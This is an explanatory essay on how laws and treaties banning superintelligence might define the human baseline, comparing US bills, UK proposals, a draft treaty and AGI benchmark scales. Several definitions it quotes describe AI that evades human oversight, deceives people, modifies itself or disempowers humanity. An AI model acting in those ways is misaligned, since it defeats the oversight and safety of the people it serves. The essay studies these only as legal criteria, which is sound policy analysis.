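# Choosing the human baseline for a legal definition of superintelligence

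## What is a human baseline, and why would a ban on superintelligence need one?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it, and the first included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. A context paragraph above the demand describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

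That description compares a machine with people, as most definitions of superintelligence do. A human baseline is the level of human performance against which a legal definition measures an AI system. Campaigners can leave the baseline vague, but a regulator deciding whether a particular system is "better than humans", and so falls under a ban, needs to know which humans it must outperform and by how much.

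Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that roughly matches human cognitive performance across most domains, though usage varies. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which on a plain reading already puts AGI above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a different human baseline for each term. Under its definitions, an AGI is about level with the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an artificial superintelligence outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. A system that performed at expert level across the board, but no higher, would fall between the two, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence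 too.

### A campaign statement and an enforceable definition

The Statement was not drafted as a statute, and the sentence that makes its demand does not define superintelligence. The "all humans" wording appears only in the context paragraph, which describes what AI companies are trying to build. The copy of the launch press release now on the institute's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition omits the Statement's "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". In the same release, Bengio warns of systems that could surpass "most individuals" within a few years.

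The difference between the two definitions hardly matters for a campaign, but in a statute it would change which systems the law covered. A system that narrowly beat every living person at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the Statement's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says in the release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Developers would still need to know whether that requirement applied to their systems.

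Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this gap part of his case against the Statement. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball objected that any operational version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball later debated the ban with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The introduction to that debate, in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, uses the "all humans" phrase to describe what the ban would cover, so the context paragraph already serves as a definition in public argument, whatever its drafters intended.

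Ball is probably right that details would lose signatures, but that doesn't mean a law could do without them. In September 2025, a lawyer argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that talk of a ban is useful rhetoric but will fail as law until someone defines what is banned. The lawyer argued that courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary crimes because society survives a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but that a vague ban on dangerous AI would invite companies to build right up to the line, much as multinationals avoid tax in ways that stop just short of evasion. The lawyer's model is arms control, where thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km are physical quantities, which are easier to measure than human performance.

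In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not cover things that need no regulation or miss things that do, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable to apply, and flexible enough to outlast technical change. Precision is also a constitutional matter in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

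Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI's generality would be suitable for legislation, mainly because it would be too vague. He would instead have legislators regulate particular capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This is a serious objection to using a human baseline at all. But his description of recursive self-improvement, taken literally, covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself, which nobody wants to ban. Dropping the comparison with people removes one source of vagueness, but the drafter still needs another way to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

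Whichever route drafters take, they will have to settle more of the definition in the text than they once did, at least in the United States. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress long relied on executive agencies to interpret and update technical terms, and that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened the agencies' authority to do so. The handbook also documents how often legislators copy definitions from one bill into another, sometimes for quite different purposes, so a loose phrase about "humans" could spread well beyond the bill it was written for.

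### From "the best human brains" to "humans"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of the vocabulary, defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind included social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. His baseline was the best individual in each field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than a single brain at many others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

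In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, Bostrom tentatively applied the term to a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording refers to "humans" and no longer to the best human brains. Bostrom may not have meant to lower the bar, since a chapter later he again wrote of "the best current human minds", but the earlier sentence alone doesn't specify which humans a superintelligence must exceed.

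A plural like "humans" can mean every member of a group or only the typical ones. "Cheetahs run faster than humans" is true of every human, including Olympic sprinters, while "men are taller than women" is true only of typical men and women. If a statute said only "exceeds humans", a court would have to decide which meaning the legislature intended.

Later definitions often refer to "humans" without saying which humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes an intellect whose capacities outstrip "those of humans in almost all meaningful fields of activity". Other definitions are more specific. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey, predating Bostrom's book, that asked about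 machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such machines within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty. There is no reason to expect the same answers if the survey had asked about surpassing the typical worker or the combined staff of a research institute.

### The choices inside "beyond human"

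A drafter has five things to settle about the comparison, besides the list of tasks on which to make it.

One choice in setting a human baseline is which people to count. Consider a program that translates Portuguese into English. Even a poor one would beat the median adult in the world, who reads no Portuguese. The same program would face serious competition from the median professional translator and may well lose to the best living literary translator.

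A human baseline also depends on how many people may work together. No single translator can put a 2,000-page technical manual into English by Friday, but an agency with fifty translators might. The Statement's "all humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together, and it doesn't specify which.

Tools make at least as much difference. An ordinary club player loses to a good chess program, but the same player using that program on a phone would be level with it, because the program would pick the moves. If the rule allows people every tool, no machine can be beyond them. As an extreme case, Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. A rule that allows no tools is hardly better, since it would compare the machine with accountants who have no calculators or even paper.

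The date matters because tools and education change. Drivers today are better at finding an address in an unfamiliar city than drivers were in 1990, although their brains have not changed. They have satellite navigation instead of paper maps. This is why Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold "a moving target".

Last comes the margin. A chess program that wins 51 games out of 100 against the world champion has outperformed the champion, and so has one that wins 99. The Statement's "significantly" seems to ask for something nearer the second, but scientists also use the word for a difference that is unlikely to be chance, however small. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) contains a margin of that statistical kind. For each family of tasks it takes the AI's average quality score, A, and the average score of a group of experts, H, and computes

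m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The AI passes a family if m reaches a set value, for instance 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. To count as superintelligent it has to pass every family, and to meet further conditions on self-improvement and coordination.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and s is 20. To pass, the AI needs a lead of 8 points if the family has 25 tasks, but only 0.4 points if it has 10,000. The formula measures how sure the tester can be that a lead exists, so a tester can reduce the required lead by adding tasks. A legislature that wants a large lead would have to specify its size separately.

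Genewein and colleagues give a fuller specification. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This covers all five choices, and the 2010 cut-off prevents the humans from building a superintelligence to help them. But they offer the definition as an illustration in a research report, and no regulator could use it as a test, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait a decade. It therefore fails Schuett's requirement of practicability, even though it specifies every element.

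### Too low and too high

A badly chosen baseline can go wrong in two directions, which Schuett calls over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness.

If the baseline is too low, the law bans useful AI that people already have. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI on their definition. Kolt cites a 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. If they are right, a ban on AI that matches an ordinary person would outlaw existing products as soon as it took effect. The Statement's organisers don't want that. Hardin's release calls for controllable AI tools in health, energy and education. A law that banned those tools would also be hard to pass and even harder to keep in force.

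If the baseline is too high, the law applies only after the danger has arrived. The lawyer's post on AGI bans gives the extreme case, a ban on whatever AI could lead to human extinction, with the outcome as the only test. Such a rule can't be enforced until the damage is done. A very demanding human baseline could have a milder version of the same fault. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI hackers and virologists that would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and a system could be that capable long before it outperformed ten thousand coordinated experts at everything. It could also speed up the development of its successors. In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Brakel is the Future of Life Institute's own policy director, and the limits he wants would apply to a way of developing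 AI, whether or not any system yet outperformed all humans.

Setting the baseline too high is harder to repair than setting it too low. A legislature can amend a law that bans too much, although some useful products will have been delayed by years. If the law applies too late, nobody may be in a position to amend it. This is a reason to choose a lower baseline, but not one so low that it stops most AI development, because governments are unlikely to adopt such a ban.

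Raising or lowering a single bar may not avoid both errors, because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. Most of the definitions above require superiority in nearly every domain, so a system's legal status would depend on its weakest domains. An AI that could break into any computer network would stay outside the ban while it remained worse than people at enough other things.

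## What human baselines do current bills and draft treaties use?

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had put forward bills to ban superintelligent AI. An earlier American bill defined superintelligence for a testing programme, and a group of researchers had drafted a treaty. Some of these texts measure AI against "human cognitive performance". In others, the test is whether a system could overpower people, so they can cover an AI that is very good at hacking but poor at most other things.

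### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing, but it would not ban superintelligence. The programme's staff would use the bill's definition of superintelligence to help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation, if that began to look likely.

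An AI meets the definition if it has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives; it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"; and it may be able to alter itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control. A system that rewrote its own code and evaded its overseers would therefore not qualify if it did worse than people at most tasks and could not easily be modified to match them.

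Requiring an AI only to "match" people is a low standard, closer to what Genewein and colleagues require of an AGI than of a superintelligence. The bill's opening section refers to AI's advance toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is broader than matching people in most domains. On a literal reading, an AI with the other two characteristics could therefore qualify as a superintelligence under the bill before it reached the human level described in that section.

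The phrase "domains or tasks" also allows two ways of counting. Suppose testers assemble 1,000 tasks in ten domains, with 600 in software and mathematics because those are easy to score. An AI that matched people on those 600 and failed all the others would match them on most tasks, but in only two of the ten domains.

The definition does not specify whose performance counts as "human", although the senators do ask that the programme's red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". The definition also covers AI that can "enable a device or software" to match people. This wording seems to count whatever the surrounding product supplies, such as a web browser or a calculator, towards the AI's performance. There is no corresponding rule about which tools the humans may use.

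Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose an updated definition of the "advanced" systems that developers must submit, and the update takes effect if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The bill has no such procedure for its definition of superintelligence, so changing the human baseline would take a new Act.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, the *S. 2938* page on LegisLetter, a site that tracks legislation, listed no later action.

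### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. At that point, Sanders's office still called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence.

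A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two alternative tests for superintelligence. The first covers any system that can, or could easily be made to, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

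The human-performance test is so close to Hawley and Blumenthal's wording that Sanders and Casar probably copied it. Adams and colleagues had warned about the habit of reusing one bill's definitions in another bill with a different purpose. In a testing programme, government scientists have to work out what a loose phrase covers. Under the Sanders–Casar proposal, a person who built a system covered by the same phrase could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

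Sanders and Casar also made the test easier to meet. "A broad range" of domains could be far fewer than "most" of them. Hawley and Blumenthal require three characteristics together, but meeting either of the Sanders–Casar tests is enough. A system that matched people across a broad range of tasks would be illegal even if it had no autonomy and could not modify itself. Axios noted that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day the summary came out, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, it would be at or near the "match" line, depending on which people it is compared with.

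The reference to the US government also loosens the disempowerment test, because a large disinformation campaign might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity. It is unclear whether the sponsors meant "undermining" as an example of how humanity might lose control or as a separate, much lower threshold.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill itself, S. 5493, on 23 September, and press accounts of it differ from the summary. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press story, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,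 Sanders* (2026) also use "exceeds". If these paraphrases are exact, the sponsors raised the threshold in three weeks, dropping "match", replacing "a broad range" with "most", and adding destruction to disempowerment.

The change to "most" is fairly credible, since nobody would naturally shorten "a broad range" to "most". The disappearance of "match" is more doubtful, because a journalist would naturally summarise "match or exceed" as "exceeds". Sanders's own office had already left out "match" when describing the ban. On the day of the announcement, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted the office's statement, which referred to AI systems that "surpass human intelligence", although the summary had "match or exceed". Including "match" would ban a system exactly as good as people, while "exceeds" alone would allow it, so small changes in how testers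 score people could change whether many systems are legal.

Prosecutors might seldom need either test, because the bill also prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in Reason magazine in November 2026, explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call mentions others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

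Schlangen argues that the list would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built, because the sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research into smarter AI. A court need not use "automate" in the press release's sense, and Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But if the list is even roughly as broad as Schlangen believes, the human baseline is almost redundant. A prosecutor who can show that a system deceives people would not need to prove that it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, which is much harder.

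The list also relies partly on a comparison with humans. AI that "greatly accelerates" research must do so relative to some slower pace, presumably that of researchers who lack it. Those researchers might have no AI at all or last year's model, and the speed-up from a new system would look much larger if they had none.

Schlangen also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk. A developer could meet that standard just by knowing that its system might exceed human performance on some plausible reading of "human".

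Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, as would Hawley and Blumenthal. Casar may return with a narrower bill. In an interview that Schlangen cites, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. Such a bill could omit a human baseline, but Schlangen points out that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

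### Two British definitions

The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill would prohibit developing superintelligent AI in the UK, restrict its precursors, and start work toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

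Its test is whether a system can neutralise or subvert "relevant human authorities". This measures the system's power against institutions instead of comparing its skills with people's, so a system could meet the test while being worse than most people at law, medicine or music. The difficulty of the test depends on which authorities are relevant, since a parish council would be much easier to subvert than the Ministry of Defence.

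Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a bill they want to introduce. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Backbench bills rarely become law against the government's wishes, so Sobel's text probably matters mainly as a model for later drafters.

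Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight "and upend international stability". ControlAI suggested that this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere if Parliament passed the amendment.

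The amendment's definition doesn't compare AI with human performance. The word "and" means that a system needs all three abilities, but these are all abilities to cause harm, and a specialised hacking system might have them without much general intelligence. That may be sensible for an emergency power, because a minister deciding whether to cut the electricity to a data centre needs to know whether the AI inside is a threat, and its scores on cognitive tasks would be of little help. But it is an odd general definition of superintelligence, because an AI could surpass every scientist alive and still not meet it so long as the AI remained under human oversight.

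### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a model treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist and offer the text as an illustration.

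The introduction to one version of the proposal describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Another uses "substantially smarter" without specifying how much smarter. The binding definition is in Article II, not the introduction, and covers any AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

Here the rest of the sentence, more than the word "superhuman", determines how capable the AI has to be, because it compares the AI with humanity's capacity to defend itself. This is a very high threshold, and it is harder to test than the definitions based on human performance. For those, a regulator can at least give an AI and a group of people the same tasks and compare the scores, whereas here the regulator would have to predict whether an attempt to destroy humanity would succeed, since nobody can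 run that trial.

Scher and colleagues don't rely on anyone making that prediction. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it. Article II then presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. The definition states the treaty's purpose, but the limits are mostly quantities of computing power, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so an inspector could enforce the treaty without comparing an AI with a person.

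Like the American legislators, Scher and colleagues borrowed some of their language, adapting the treaty's definition of AI from Senator Chuck Grassley's whistleblower protection bill. They concede that the definition may be too broad because it could include spellcheckers. A whistleblower law can safely cover spellcheckers because it only protects the people who report problems with them.

### Tools, dates and the people in the comparison

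The table sets out the wording of each text. For the introduced version of S. 5493 it follows the press accounts.

| Text | Comparator | Margin | Rule on human tools | Reference date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (US, September 2025) | "Human cognitive performance", population unspecified | Match or exceed in most domains or tasks, plus two further characteristics | None | None |
| Sanders–Casar summary (US, 3 September 2026) | The same phrase, or humanity | Match or exceed across a broad range of domains or tasks, or able to disempower | None | None |
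| S. 5493 as reported (US, 23 September 2026) | Human cognitive performance, or humanity | Exceed in most domains or tasks, or able to destroy or disempower | None reported | None reported |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK, September 2026) | "Relevant human authorities" | Able to neutralise or subvert them | None in the test quoted above | None in the test quoted above |
| Kill-switch amendment (UK) | No human performer | Able to do three kinds of harm | None | None |
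| Draft international agreement (2025) | Humanity | Superhuman enough to destroy it | None in the definition | None in the definition |

None of these wordings mentions AI-assisted humans or sets a date for the comparison. The American bills come closest to an ordinary human baseline, but they do not specify whether "human" means a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person in the field.

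The gap would cause the most trouble in the Sanders–Casar ban, because the ban carries prison sentences. Suppose Congress passed such a law in 2027 and prosecutors charged a developer in 2031. The prosecutors show that the developer's system audits company accounts better than any accountant could in 2027, and they have similar evidence for most other tasks. The developer's lawyers reply that accountants in 2031 all work with AI and do just as well as the system. A court would normally give the words the meaning they had when Congress passed them, but "human cognitive performance" could still refer to performance in 2031, just as "the average wage" in a law presumably means the average wage in whatever year the question comes up.

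If the doubt persisted, the developer might well win, because American courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, though only after other methods of interpretation have failed. The developer would benefit most if the court read the statute as comparing its system with people who have the best AI tools available in 2031. The human-performance part of the ban would then cover less and less as those tools improved, even though Congress had never decided to narrow it.

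The omission does less harm in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because Department of Energy staff could compare a system with unaided adults, professionals, and professionals using AI, and report all the results to Congress.

Whether an AI meets a test of disempowerment depends on the tools people have at the time, even if the drafters don't mention tools or dates. A government under attack would defend itself with everything it had, including its own AI. An AI able to spread an engineered disease might destroy humanity in a year when vaccines took twelve months to develop but fail in a later year when they took two weeks. Under the draft treaty, the same system would then be a superintelligence in the first year but not in the second. This is easier to defend than a moving baseline for skills, because better defences do make the system less dangerous, but it means that an AI's legal status could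 depend on the state of vaccine research.

An earlier treaty specified its human baseline more carefully. Scher and colleagues reproduce part of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before it spreads. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning to "the naked eye or to the eye with corrective eyesight devices". Its baseline therefore includes glasses but seems to exclude binoculars. A superintelligence bill could also list the tools that its baseline human may use, although the list for cognitive work would have to be much longer.

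## Would a median-human baseline ban AI that already exists?

If a legal definition says only "human," a court might well read it as the typical human rather than every human, since that is what people usually mean in such comparisons. The court would then measure an AI system against an ordinary adult.

A median-human baseline is performance at the 50th percentile of a stated population. Some researchers already read "human-level" in roughly this sense. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who took the term to mean "at least as intelligent as an average human". He reserved "superintelligence" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

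A statute that bans AI that can "match or exceed" the median human in most domains would ban AGI, which Genewein and colleagues place at about the level of the median human. Deleting "match" would change little, because a system at the 51st percentile exceeds the median. A developer on trial would argue that "human" means the best humans, and might win because the word is ambiguous. But few companies would want to build a product whose legality depended on that argument.

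### DeepMind's percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on these distinctions. It rates AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can handle. An "emerging" system, at level 1, does about as well as an unskilled human or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "expert" one the 90th. Level 4, first called "virtuoso" and later "exceptional", begins at the 99th. A "superhuman" system, at level 5, outperforms everyone.

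A narrow system can rate high on the scale for its one task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the table in which the chess computer Deep Blue is at level 4. A general system has to perform at a given level on most tasks, but not all, to be rated at that level, so a competent AGI could be superhuman at chess and still hopeless at a few other things.

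A ban with a median-human baseline would start to apply at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI", which is three levels below superintelligence. They thought this level probably best fits many existing definitions of AGI. They put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1, because these wrote short essays and simple code competently but were still weak at mathematics and factual accuracy.

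Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, cited the scale in a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about a moratorium on superintelligence. He said the DeepMind paper, although it is about AGI, has the best definition of superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). He also said that general AI was still at level 1 but that the next generation of frontier models would probably reach level 2. He did not want to ban AI at level 2. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and asked the government to consult on regulating general AI and to consider requiring companies by law to open their models to safety testing. A median-human ban would treat level 2, where he thought regulation should begin, as if it were level 5, which he considered superintelligence.

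### Which adults set the median?

The word "skilled" makes DeepMind's median much higher. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. If a share f of all adults have a skill, and each of them is better at it than anyone who lacks it, the median skilled adult outperforms a share 1 − f/2 of all adults. If 40% of adults have the skill, their median is at the 80th percentile of all adults. If only 2% have it, as might be true of computer programming, their median is at the 99th. The median of all adults can't program at all, so a system that writes one short working program already exceeds it.

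For most professional tasks, a median over all adults sets almost no bar. In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd objects that beating randomly selected humans "isn't very interesting", since employers hire specialists.

One compromise is to restrict the sample by education. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that shares three authors with the levels paper, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Testers would give the people and the AI the same tasks in ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each. According to the paper, a system that scores below the sample median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.

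In the United States, the education requirement changes the median only slightly. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) uses 2022 census figures in which 9% of adults aged 25 and over have no high-school diploma. Excluding them moves the median adult, ranked by schooling, from some college but no degree to a two-year associate degree. But in a country where most adults never finished secondary school, the same rule would exclude the majority. A national statute might reasonably refer to the adults of its own country, but a treaty would have to specify whose schooling counts.

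### A well-educated adult, in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding baseline than the median human. To count as AGI under its definition, an AI must be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". If "well-educated" means having a bachelor's degree, 63% of American adults don't meet that standard.

They divide cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, which they split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), theory of mind (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to an unstated rule (1%). A score of 100% signifies AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's models:

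| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

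A simple total lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%, although a person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold down most jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequacy in every domain, and varies the method of averaging with an exponent p:

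AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score between 0 and 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. Smaller values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. With the scores in the table, GPT-5 falls to 49% when p is 0.5, and its score also approaches 0 as p does, because in that limit a single domain score of 0 makes the overall score 0.

Courts would face a similar choice, but without a formula. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two of the ten domains, so on this evidence it did not match a well-educated adult in "most domains", the breadth that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires. It is much less clear whether two domains, plus nearly full marks in a third, amount to "a broad range", the phrase in Sanders and Casar's summary.

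These scores are now old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) still relied on the 2025 evaluation to conclude that the tested systems fail the well-educated-adult standard. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%.

### The models of late 2026

In September 2026, Greg Brockman gave his personal view that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra marked its arrival, he told reporters "I think it might be about this model", but left users to decide. Android Authority reports that he stopped short of declaring Astra to be AGI on the company's behalf, and that he described AGI as more of a "mission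 concept or spiritual concept" than a contractual trigger. These remarks would not help a court decide which humans Astra matches.

The models easily outperform the median adult at much of the work people do on a computer. Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Genewein and colleagues mention other AI systems that moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, or found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. The typical adult could manage the tax return but would not know how to begin the other tasks.

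Astra also does well in situations that are new to it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, according to a quote on OpenAI's launch page. The foundation also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that the benchmark covers a very specific part of human intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for the "general" part of AGI.

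There is evidence that ordinary people are still better than AI at some things, but it goes out of date quickly. In early 2026 Todd listed cognitive tasks at which AI was worse than almost all humans. It couldn't manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It was bad at piloting drones, running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam it, and judging its own confidence. It also couldn't beat Pokémon games that children can finish.

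Astra has probably overtaken some of this list. Todd included simple web navigation, but in OpenAI's demonstration video Astra booked a tennis court while it was building a game. One successful booking doesn't show that Astra can do this as reliably as a typical adult who knows how, and Axios cautioned that it "remains to be seen" how well Astra handles advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. Long projects and lasting memory seem the most likely weaknesses to remain, because the earlier models were so poor at them.

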